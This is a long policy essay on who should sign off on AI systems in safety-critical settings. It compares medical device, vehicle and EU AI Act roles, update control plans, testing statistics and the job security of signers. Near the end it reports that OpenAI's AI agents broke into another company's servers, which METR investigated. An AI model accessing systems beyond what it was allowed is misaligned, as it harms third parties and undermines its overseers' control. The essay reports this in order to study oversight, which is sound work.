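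The person must ensure that the company checks each device against its quality system before release, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents to the authorities. The regulation doesn't expressly allow the person to block a release, but it forbids the manufacturer to disadvantage them for doing the job properly, which resembles the protection that NiFhaolain and colleagues want for AI Architects. Someone who refuses to confirm that the checks took place is therefore in a better legal position than an English safety officer, but management can still overrule them.

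The role resembles that of the technical manager in a German craft firm, since both are tied to a company and answer for other people's work. German chambers normally reject a freelance technical manager, but the EU lets a manufacturer with fewer than 50 employees and no more than 10 million euros in turnover or assets use an external expert, provided that person is permanently and continuously available. Article 15 sets no limit on how many small companies one consultant may serve.

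The compliance person matters less than this suggests, because an outside body also assesses most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It audits the company's quality system and reviews technical documents before the product can be sold. Manufacturers name the compliance person in a European database, but the entry doesn't show whether that person has ever held back a product. This makes it hard to separate the person's effect from the audit's.

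A company can also stay outside medical device law by describing its product differently. Under British law, as under EU law, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends. HSSIB found that many makers of prescribing software say theirs is not a medical device, for instance because it only displays an allergy warning that another program generates. No regulator routinely checks the maker's decision.

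### The supervisor of a driverless vehicle

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) requires a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), a person who can switch off the driving function from outside the vehicle and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. A 2022 ordinance sets out the required technical qualification. An engineering degree in a suitable field, such as automotive engineering, is one way to meet it.

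Suppose a driverless shuttle bus comes up behind a broken-down van and cannot pass it without illegally crossing a solid centre line. The bus has to stop in a safe place with its hazard lights on and send the supervisor a proposed way around the van, with enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger anyone. The bus then checks the instruction itself and must not carry it out if it detects a danger to people, for example because a cyclist has just appeared.

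The supervisor doesn't have to watch the bus all the time. The vehicle must detect when it has reached its limits and request help, and if it signals that the supervisor should switch off the driving function, the supervisor must do so immediately. This spares the supervisor from watching a screen for hours, but it relies on the vehicle detecting its own problems, so the bus won't request help if it mistakes a child for a shadow.

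The Federal Motor Transport Authority, not the supervisor, approves the vehicle for the road, and a state authority approves the area where it may drive. The vehicle's keeper must maintain its safety systems and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties. German law on these vehicles thus covers the person, the firm, the product and the place of use, while neither the Crafts Code nor the English health standards cover all four.

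Under the same arrangement, a state body would approve the switching software and check each grid company's network before a control-room engineer used the software. The engineer's qualification would then matter mainly in unusual situations. A safe stop would be harder to arrange, though, because a bus can usually pull over but a grid has to keep running.

It will be hard to tell from accident figures how much the supervisor contributes to safety, because all four kinds of control apply at once. That contribution will also depend on the number of vehicles per supervisor, for which the Road Traffic Act sets no maximum. A supervisor with fifty buses, unlike one with two, may get into the habit of pressing the release button without studying the picture of the broken-down van.

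### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer, meaning a company that uses a high-risk system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For the switching software, the deployer is the grid company, and the overseer would probably be an engineer in the control room.

The Act requires no degree, examination or minimum experience for this engineer. The grid company decides who is competent, and no authority has to confirm the choice in advance. This is flexible, since overseeing switching software requires different knowledge from overseeing software that sorts job applications. But a company can also meet the requirement on paper by giving the most junior engineer on the shift a one-hour course, at least until an authority investigates.

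Article 14 puts a matching duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that the overseer can understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, ignore or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system safely. The provider must also account for people's tendency to trust machines too much. For one use, remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such two-person rule for power lines.

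The overseer thus has the technical means to reject a bad recommendation, but the duty to suspend the whole system falls on the grid company. If the company has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. If the overseer wants to stop and the management doesn't, the outcome depends on how much authority the company has given the overseer. A company that breaches its duties as a deployer can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

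These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the resulting amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*.

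Under Article 111, most systems already on the market at the new date become subject to the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. If the vendor starts selling its switching software in the summer of 2027, the forty grid companies could therefore use it for some time without a legal duty to assign an overseer.

Until the duty applies, the English hospitals are the best guide to what might go wrong. They also had to assign a job to a competent person, and many chose someone who was already busy. The AI Act at least requires the deployer to support the overseer, and an authority could read "support" as including enough time.

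### How the provider assesses its own system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, for instance on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For critical infrastructure, Article 43 prescribes a procedure called internal control, in which the provider carries out the whole assessment itself.

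The vendor of the switching software would check that its quality management system complies with the Act. It would then compare the technical documentation with each requirement, and verify that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. If everything is in order, the vendor can issue a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system without having to show the software to an outside body.

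Outside bodies have a larger role in assessing other kinds of AI. A provider of biometric systems needs an outside assessment if it hasn't fully applied the recognised technical standards, or if no such standards exist. AI in a medical device or a lift is assessed under the law for that product, which often involves an outside body. Software that could cause a blackout currently needs less outside scrutiny than software that reads X-rays, though the Commission can extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure without a new act of parliament.

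Self-assessment can be reasonable, since German electrical firms also test their own wiring. But unlike those firms, the vendor doesn't need a qualified technical manager and has to decide for itself how many wrong recommendations are acceptable.

Someone must sign the declaration of conformity, and it must give that person's name and position. The signature binds the company and makes it responsible for complying with the Act. Because the Act requires no qualification or licence for signing, the signature doesn't show that the signer is competent, and a sales director could sign for the switching software after reading a summary.

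| Role | Required qualification | Reserved task | Power to stop | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical manager of an electrical firm | Master's certificate or an equivalent | Directing the firm's technical work | Final say on technical questions in the firm | The chamber checks the appointment but rarely the work |
| District chimney sweep | Master's certificate or an equivalent, and a state appointment | Approving and inspecting heating installations | Can shut down an installation in immediate danger | The county or city supervises the sweep |
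| Clinical safety officer | Professional registration as a clinician and a short course | Leading the risk assessment | None in the hospital; its executives decide | No routine check |
| Compliance person for medical devices | Relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | Ensuring checks before release and reports afterwards | No express veto, but legal protection from disadvantage | An outside body audits most makers of diagnostic or treatment software |
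| Technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle | Technical qualification, such as an engineering degree | Releasing manoeuvres the vehicle proposes | Can switch off the driving function | Authorities approve the vehicle and the area |
| Overseer under the AI Act | Competence and training, as judged by the employer | Overseeing the system in use | Can reject a recommendation or stop the system; the employer must suspend use if there is a serious risk | Authorities can investigate once the duty applies |

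The vehicle supervisor and the AI Act's overseer both work with a system that somebody else has already released. Only the clinical safety officer and the compliance person help decide whether to release a system, and it is not clear that either can block a release. In December 2027, it will be lawful for the switching software to be installed in forty control rooms even if nobody has tested the qualifications of the person who approved it.

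## When the approved system changes

Even a good signer's approval covers only the software as it was on the day of the tests. House wiring changes little after approval, but switching software can change substantially within a month, and the grid company using it may not notice.

### Who changes the software, and who finds out

Suppose the vendor built its switching software partly on another company's language model, which reads the repair crews' work orders. When a better model comes out, the vendor may swap it in. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes such a swap in software that screens job applicants. In that example, the new model significantly changes the accuracy of the whole product. New models arrive quickly. Between 5 and 19 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google released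 Gemini 3.1 Pro. A vendor can usually keep using an older version, but only until the model's maker retires it.

The vendor may also retrain its own model on recent data. This can raise average accuracy but still make the software worse in some places. For example, the switching software might do better in cities and worse in mountain valleys, which supply few of the training examples.

Other changes do not alter the model itself. The vendor can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, connect the model to a new source of data, or loosen a filter that blocks doubtful answers. It can also give the model a tool that operates switches directly, when previously the software only gave advice.

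The grid company makes changes too. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department lowers the cut-off for its shortlist on the vendor's settings page. A control room could lower the confidence level at which a recommendation appears on the screen, or halve the number of operators who check the recommendations. The company knows about these changes, but the vendor and the signer may not.

Sometimes the grid changes while the software stays the same. As households add solar panels and electric car chargers, power flows through the network in patterns that were rare in the training data. No one notifies the company of this, so it finds out only if somebody compares the software's recent results with its earlier ones.

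Changes to connected systems are the hardest to follow. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, from another vendor, monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to adjust how readily it raises an alarm. When the first vendor improves its estimates for elderly patients in a routine update, the scores mean something slightly different, and the alarm system may start missing patients even though its own software hasn't changed. The switching software would have the same problem if another company updated the program that forecasts demand.

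The AI Act has few rules on who must tell whom about such changes, according to CERRE. It doesn't appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to inform the original provider. Vendors also try out new versions on randomly chosen users of a live product, and it is unclear whether the law treats this as testing or as putting the new version into use. A grid company that wants to be told about every change, including experiments, should therefore require this in its contract.

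### What it costs to check every update

Suppose a large grid operator uses the switching software at 40 sites and receives 13 updates a year. A full review takes a signer 15 days, plus a day at each site to check the update against the local network. NSPE's principle that an upgrade deserves as much care as the first launch would require both the review and the site checks for every update.

The operator could instead agree on a pre-approved change plan, which describes the changes the vendor may make without new approval. Suppose 10 of the 13 updates fall within the plan. For each of these, the signer visits no sites and spends two days confirming that the vendor followed the plan.

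| Signer's work in a year | Full review of every update | Ten updates under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Full central reviews | 13 × 15 = 195 days | 3 × 15 = 45 days |
| Site checks | 13 × 40 = 520 days | 3 × 40 = 120 days |
| Short reviews | none | 10 × 2 = 20 days |
| Total | 715 days | 185 days |
| Signers needed, at 200 days each | about 3.6 | about 0.9 |

The plan saves 530 days, 400 of them by skipping site visits. The operator accepts the risk that an update will pass the vendor's tests but fail on a particular local network, where nobody will have checked it before it goes live. The English hospitals' uneven results with the same prescribing software showed that this risk is serious.

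The shorter central review could also miss the same danger in all ten updates. In two days, a signer can check that the vendor ran the agreed tests and that the results met the agreed limits, but those checks won't reveal a danger the tests don't cover.

The operator could buy back some safety by installing each of the ten updates at four randomly chosen sites first and having the signer check those. This would add 40 days a year. If an update caused trouble at half the sites, at least one of the four would be affected about 95 percent of the time. If it caused trouble at only four of the 40, the chance would be

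1 − (36 × 35 × 34 × 33) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 36 percent.

A small sample usually catches common faults but is likely to miss those specific to one valley. The operator would do better to include its most unusual networks every time and choose only the remaining sites at random.

### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts such plans for medical devices that contain AI. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, and makers can choose whether to submit one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts. The maker first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update, and states the limits each new version must meet. Finally, it assesses the benefits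 and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The agency reviews the plan along with the device. If the maker later carries out a listed change exactly as the plan describes, it only has to record the change in its own quality system, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Otherwise, it has to check whether the ordinary rules require a new application.

One of the FDA's examples is a camera system that highlights possible cancers and comes with an imaging drug. Its plan allows updates that speed up detection, provided the system still meets set limits for missed cancers and false alarms. The maker retrains the model and it becomes 20 percent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the update needs no new application. A version for use with a different dose of the drug does need a new application, because the plan doesn't mention doses and the change could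 significantly affect safety.

The FDA wants only a limited number of changes in a plan, and each must be specific enough to test and keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patient can qualify, and so can support for another make of scanner. By the same standard, the vendor of the switching software could list retraining on recent measurements or support for a new type of sensor. It could not list "general improvements", and permission to operate switches directly would go well beyond the software's intended use of giving advice.

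The agency also recommends that makers tell users about the changes, for instance through a version history or updated instructions. A hospital would then have more information than many grid companies can expect under the AI Act. But a hospital that is notified only after an update can't test it beforehand.

A plan can let quality slip if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose it allows a new version to make up to 5 percent more dangerous recommendations than its predecessor, and ten updates in a row use the full allowance. The rate is then

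1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original one, or 63 percent higher, and no single update has broken the plan.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, worked under a stricter plan. The updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original device, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The maker also compared the update's results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's, and made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training set and the test set. A plan for the switching software should likewise measure every update against the version the signer first approved.

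Most makers don't use these plans. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Some of the other makers may not intend to change their models. Others may not yet know what they will want to change, so they can't put it in a plan.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

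The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the EU's general guide to product rules applies here, as CERRE expects, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the change does not affect.

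Under the EU AI Act, a provider can make changes without a new assessment if it foresaw, assessed and documented them at the start. This is in effect a pre-approved change plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the plan needs. A provider therefore has good reason to describe its future changes as broadly as it can.

In the United States, an agency reviews the plan and can reject it. The vendor of the switching software would assess its own product. It would write the list of permitted changes, approve the list, and later decide whether an update was on it. A substantial update would need "new approval", but the vendor would do that assessment too. An authority can object afterwards, but by then the update may have been running in forty control rooms for months.

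A grid company that itself makes a substantial modification to an approved system takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment. This sensibly puts those duties on whoever made the change, but it also gives the company a reason to describe a risky change as a mere adjustment of settings.

CERRE wants the EU's AI Office to keep routine updates outside the definition of substantial modification, so that providers don't delay improvements to avoid the paperwork. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition. But the argument has merit, and the paper also suggests that, as a safeguard, an authority could require periodic checks of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. For the switching software, a yearly comparison with the first approved version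 would do this.

### How car makers update software

Carmakers can use software updates to change the braking or steering of cars they have already sold. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, regulates these updates mainly through the manufacturer. An approval authority examines how the company manages its updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The authority may check at any time whether the company still complies, and can withdraw the certificate if it doesn't. In Britain, the process involves interviews and an audit of the management system, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

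Before each software update, the vehicle manufacturer has to work out whether it affects any system that the authorities approved. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the EU's Spanish version of UN Regulation No. 156, lists what the manufacturer must consider, such as whether the original test results still apply to the changed vehicle. If the approval isn't affected, the manufacturer records its reasoning and can send the update without asking anyone. Otherwise, it needs an extension of the approval or a new one.

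A new radio menu would normally pass, but software that changes how the brakes respond might invalidate the old tests. The manufacturer makes this judgment itself, much as the switching software's vendor would, but in the manufacturer's case an authority has already examined how it makes such decisions and can look at the records later.

| Rule | What an authority checks beforehand | What goes through without new approval |
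|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The list of changes and the tests for each | Listed changes made exactly as planned |
| AI Act, for critical infrastructure | Nothing; the provider assesses itself | Changes the provider foresaw and assessed, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose |
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer's way of managing updates, and the vehicle type | Updates that, on the manufacturer's assessment, don't affect an approval |

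The car rule requires the manufacturer to know which vehicles an update is meant for and to check that it suits their last known hardware and software. A similar check for the switching software would at least catch an update that doesn't fit the equipment at one of the grid operator's 40 sites.

The regulation also says that a wireless update needing skilled work to complete, such as recalibrating a sensor, may go ahead only with a competent person present or in control. Although the regulation is about companies, this provision requires a qualified person, and only where the work needs the skill. A grid operator could similarly let routine updates install themselves but require an engineer on site whenever an update changes how the software reads the local sensors.

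### Freezing the approved version

The operator could avoid most of this by refusing all updates. The signer would approve one version, record a digital fingerprint of its files, and let the operator run only that version. Anyone could then check whether the software in a control room matched what the signer had tested.

Some makers of medical AI already sell frozen models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* attributes this to the cost and paperwork of a new assessment in the EU. A frozen model loses accuracy as patients, medical practice and measuring equipment change. Frozen switching software would also lose accuracy on a grid that gains solar parks every year.

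Freezing also delays security patches. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the database program that the switching software uses, and the supplier issues a patch the same day. If the operator requires a full review and has only one signer, the central work takes 15 working days and the site checks take 40, so the last control room gets the patch after eleven weeks. Attackers who read the same announcement can exploit the flaw there until then.

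A better rule would freeze the model, its instructions and its tools, but let the operator patch the software around them quickly. Before installing a patch, the operator could replay a few thousand recorded network situations and compare the system's recommendations with and without the patch. The signer would then have either fairly good evidence that the patch changed nothing that matters, or a short list of differing cases to examine.

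A security patch can still cause an accident, for instance by slowing the software so much that its recommendations arrive too late. In an emergency, the operator has to weigh this risk against the danger of an attack, and may choose to install the patch first and have the signer review it within days. The operator should also keep the old version ready. But going back to it restores the flaw, so it may be safer for the control room to switch lines by hand until the review is finished.

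The vendor can't always freeze the system either. If the language model runs on its maker's computers, the vendor depends on that company to keep the old version available. A signer who wants a frozen system should ask whether the vendor has its own copy of the model, or at least a contract that says how long the old version will stay available.

### Going back to inspect

The district chimney sweep returns twice in seven years and also after certain building work. The switching software would be updated 91 times in seven years, so its inspections would have to be much closer together. The signer would need 40 days a year to visit each site once.

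These visits would be most useful for finding changes that no update notice mentions and that a review at the vendor's office would miss. The signer could look for altered settings and newly connected programs, and ask operators whether they still check the recommendations.

Visits would also have to follow particular events, such as an update outside the plan or the construction of a new substation or large solar park near a site. Saparning would also let an authority suspend a certificate when the model's performance drifts, and would publish the suspension so that insurers and other users could see it. The authority could also make more frequent reassessments a condition of approval, which would suit a site where the grid is changing fast.

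Someone has to notice the drift first, and the interlock's records could help. Suppose it normally rejects 20 recommendations a month across the 40 sites. Chance alone moves that number up or down by about 4 or 5, so a month with 35 rejections would be a good reason to send the signer. A month without an unusual rise is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the interlock can't block dangers its rules don't cover.

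With a yearly visit to every site and the four early checks for each update under the plan, the signer's work comes to

185 + 40 + 40 = 265 days a year,

or about 1.3 signers. That is still far below the 3.6 needed to review everything in full, and it restores some of the local checks that the plan gave up. Visits after unexpected events would come on top.

### How long a signer stays qualified

A German master's certificate lasts for life, which is tolerable partly because electricity behaves as it did when the master learned the trade. Some of what a signer for the switching software needs to know is just as stable, such as what happens when a line carries too much current, but knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster. Someone who learned to test models that only give advice may not know how to test one that plans several steps and uses tools.

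The rules change too. The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025, so a signer who had carefully studied the first version had an outdated document eight months later.

The proposals to license AI professionals address this problem but do little to solve it. NiFhaolain and colleagues would give their AI Architect a professional duty to keep up with the technology, and NSPE calls for continuous education. Neither specifies what the professional would have to prove or how often.

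A German installer card can last five years, which would be too long for a signer. The carmakers' certificate lasts three years, which might suit general knowledge of testing, but an authority would be guessing at first and should adjust the interval as it learns how many signers fail. A change in the kind of system should also require a further test. For example, a signer qualified for software that recommends switching operations would need one before approving software that carries them out.

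A practical test would be better than attendance at a course, which would prove little. It could be like the fault-finding that German grid operators require of some electricians. Examiners could give the signer an updated system with several hidden faults, such as a changed alarm threshold or test data that also appeared in training. To pass, the signer would have to find the dangerous faults and explain which results would justify refusing approval. Examiners could replace the practice system every year, whereas a written paper on AI that took as long to update as the American engineering examination would be out of date before anyone took it.

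The examiners would also have to stay current, and many of the people who could do so are employed by AI companies. An authority would need either to hire them away with high enough pay or to borrow them for short periods, and to keep them from examining their own employers' products.

Signers would also need time to learn. Under the change plan without the extra checks, a single signer is busy for 185 of 200 working days. That leaves three weeks a year for incidents, training and any retest, and a serious blackout could easily use up all of that time.

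If a signer fails the retest, the authority must decide what happens to the systems that person has already approved. It could sensibly follow the car regulation, under which existing vehicle approvals remain valid when a manufacturer's certificate for managing updates expires. The switching software could likewise keep running on its last approved version while the operator looks for another signer. But the next security patch might arrive within days, so an operator with 40 control rooms would be unwise to depend on a single signer.

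## What a signature on an AI system can attest

When an electrician tests the insulation of a household circuit, the published standard requires a reading of at least one million ohms, and a passing reading covers the whole length of the cable. Someone signing for the switching software has no such number to check. They see how the software performed in a sample of situations, read the vendor's documents about the rest, and have to infer how it will behave in situations nobody tried.

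### What passing a test shows

Suppose the signer replays 3,000 recorded network situations and the software makes no dangerous recommendation in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate of dangerous recommendations were one in 1,000, the software would still get through all 3,000 about 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

So the signer can be fairly confident only that the rate of dangerous recommendations is below one in 1,000. If the forty control rooms together receive 2,000 recommendations a day, a rate just under that limit would mean about two dangerous ones every day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the signer would need about three million situations without a failure.

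The calculation also assumes that future situations will resemble the recorded ones, but records from ten mild winters are little help in judging how a system will handle an ice storm. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) calls testing unsatisfactory for learned software because the range of possible situations is so large and engineers struggle to define how much of it a set of tests covers. Terrier, who directs research on critical software at the French research body CEA, adds that an engineer can trace any value in a conventional program back to the requirement behind it, but generally can't do this for a neural network. Reading the vendor's documents therefore can't fill the gaps that the tests leave.

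Software built on a language model may also answer the same question differently on a second try. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 79 percent of single runs gave the same verdict with all three random starting values. The averages were very stable, so its benchmark can rank models well. But a control room acts on single answers, and a repair crew can still get a bad one from a system with a good average.

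*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four close variants of a question. All five scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

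Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four unrelated questions all right only about 89 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family around a question that some model had already got wrong, so errors are more common in their test than in ordinary use. Images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so software that reads only numbers may do better.

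A single-try score of 97 percent does not measure how consistently the system stays right when a situation changes slightly, which is what the signer most needs to know. To check this, the signer should take one network situation, alter it slightly twenty times, and count how often the recommendation stays right. The signer should also ask which model the product uses, because the gap between the best and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

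### Standards without a limit

Electricians have a limit to measure against because a committee agreed on one. Committees are working on AI too, but so far they have mostly produced procedures and advice.

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, requires engineers to rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. It deals with hazards from malfunctions, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). A neural network that mistakes a white lorry for the sky has not malfunctioned in this sense, because every part of it works as built. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska and colleagues (2026) checked the industry's standards against five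 known limitations of neural networks, including poor performance on unfamiliar input, and found that ISO 26262 covers none of them.

Two newer documents fill part of this gap. ISO 21448 addresses functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements from sources such as a definition of the inputs, a safety analysis and weaknesses that appear in use. This is a sensible way to arrive at a limit, but each developer still has to choose the number.

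For other industries, the main published document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes methods and risk factors for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and for AI that helps design safety functions. As a technical report, it contains information but no requirements. Germany adopted it in July 2025 under a VDE number, which puts it in the same catalogue as the electricians' rules. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation, and BSI, the British standards body, lists processes, techniques and system designs in its scope. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

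Until somebody publishes a limit on how often the software may err, the signer has to set that limit as well as judge how often the software does err. Judging the error rate is a technical matter, but setting the limit means deciding how much danger a town or a repair crew should accept, and an engineer has no special right to decide that. An electrician never has to decide how many electric shocks are tolerable. A public authority could at least set the limit for the switching software before the industry agrees on how to measure its error rate.

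### One misjudgment at a thousand sites

Suppose a signer has a 1 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If 1,000 signers each examine a different system at a different site, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will leave 10 faulty sites on average. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1,

so the number will usually be between 4 and 16. Now suppose one signer approves one model that all 1,000 sites use. The average is still 10, but the individual outcomes are completely different.

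| | 1,000 separate approvals | One approval of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty sites | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 100 |
| Chance that no site is faulty | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 percent |
| Chance that every site is faulty | Practically zero | 1 percent |

If each fault injured one person at one site, the two arrangements would be equally bad on average. But blackouts do more harm when they happen together, because a grid company in trouble relies on its neighbours for power, repair crews and spare transformers. If one network in 100 fails, the other 99 can provide these, but none can if all 100 fail in the same storm, and hospitals then run out of diesel for their generators.

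The shared model also has an advantage, because the sites can pool their review effort. At 15 days each, 1,000 separate reviews would take 15,000 working days. If the sites spent a tenth of that time on the shared model and cut the chance of missing a fault to 0.1 percent, the average number of faulty sites would fall from 10 to 1. The first site to notice a fault could also warn the rest. But if a vendor sells to 1,000 sites after a single 15-day review, it benefits from the saved work while the sites bear the risk of a missed fault.

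Buying from different vendors gives only limited protection against systems failing together. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models from different makers attempted 2,876 tasks three times each. All eight failed every attempt on 461 tasks, or 16 percent. If each model had failed on 40 percent of the tasks and the failures had been unrelated, all eight would have failed together on fewer than one task in 1,000. Some overlap is to be expected because some tasks are harder than others. An ice storm would likewise be hard for every vendor's software at once.

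The same caution applies to signers. A thousand people who all rely on the vendor's own test report are not making 1,000 independent judgments.

### Dividing the responsibility

The vendor's signer can examine the software but has never seen the substation in the mountain valley. The grid company's signer, who does know the substation, can't inspect the model. If the vendor built on another company's language model, even the vendor's signer can't examine all of the software.

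Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* says engineers "should only approve work that they understand sufficiently" and can justify. Read literally, this advice would prevent either signer from approving the whole system. The note, from an umbrella body for national engineering associations, mainly concerns engineers who use AI to prepare their own reports and designs. Those engineers can check a finished calculation line by line, whereas a signer for the switching software approves recommendations that it hasn't yet produced.

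| Who signs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's signer alone | Knows the software and its test history | Doesn't know the site |
| The grid company's signer alone | Knows the network and the people at risk | Has to trust the vendor about the model |
| Both, each for their own part | Each judges what they know | Dangers between the two parts may escape both |
| One lead signer for everything | Nobody can shift the blame | Answers for work they can't inspect |
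| An inspector appointed by the state | Doesn't depend on either company for work | Depends on what both companies disclose |

A system can be dangerous even when both signatures on it are correct. Suppose the vendor tested its software with measurements that arrive every second, but an old substation sends them every thirty seconds. The vendor's signer truthfully attests that the software handles accurate measurements well, and the grid company's signer that the substation's sensors are accurate. Nobody has considered the delay, and the software recommends sending more current through a line that became overloaded twenty seconds ago.

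Both signatures would refer to the same written list of conditions. The vendor's signer would attest that dangerous recommendations stay below a stated rate if every condition on the list holds, including a maximum delay. The grid company's signer would attest that each condition holds at the site. The vendor's signer should be responsible for making sure the list is complete, because only someone with access to the tests knows which assumptions they rest on. If the maker of the language model won't supply a similar list, the vendor's signer has to treat the model as an unknown part and rely on tests and the interlock.

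This arrangement is fairer than Sharma's rule from the Kansas City walkway case, which makes whoever gives final approval responsible for everything. An engineer who approves a walkway can ask for the calculation, but a grid engineer may have no right to see the AI model.

### Signers who can lose their jobs

Most of these signers would work for the company that loses a sale or a launch if they refuse to sign. NiFhaolain and colleagues would protect their AI Architect from dismissal for doing the job properly. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard this protection could be to apply.

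On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers the week before. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a thorough investigation found the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

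*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, gives the researchers' own account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's servers in July. He later wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. He says that senior managers knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access, that it did not, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny being the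 source of a leak to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the letter gives only one side. None of the three appears to have had the power to block a release, although Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. But a court that had to protect a dismissed signer would also have trouble telling who was right. A signer handles confidential test results and has to discuss some of them with outsiders, so an employer that wants to remove the signer will often be able to find a policy breach. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the METR investigation while it was under way. A law would therefore have to state in advance what a signer may show to an outside examiner. It could also make the employer prove that it had another reason for the dismissal.

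Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives had asked OpenAI to protect its whistleblowers.

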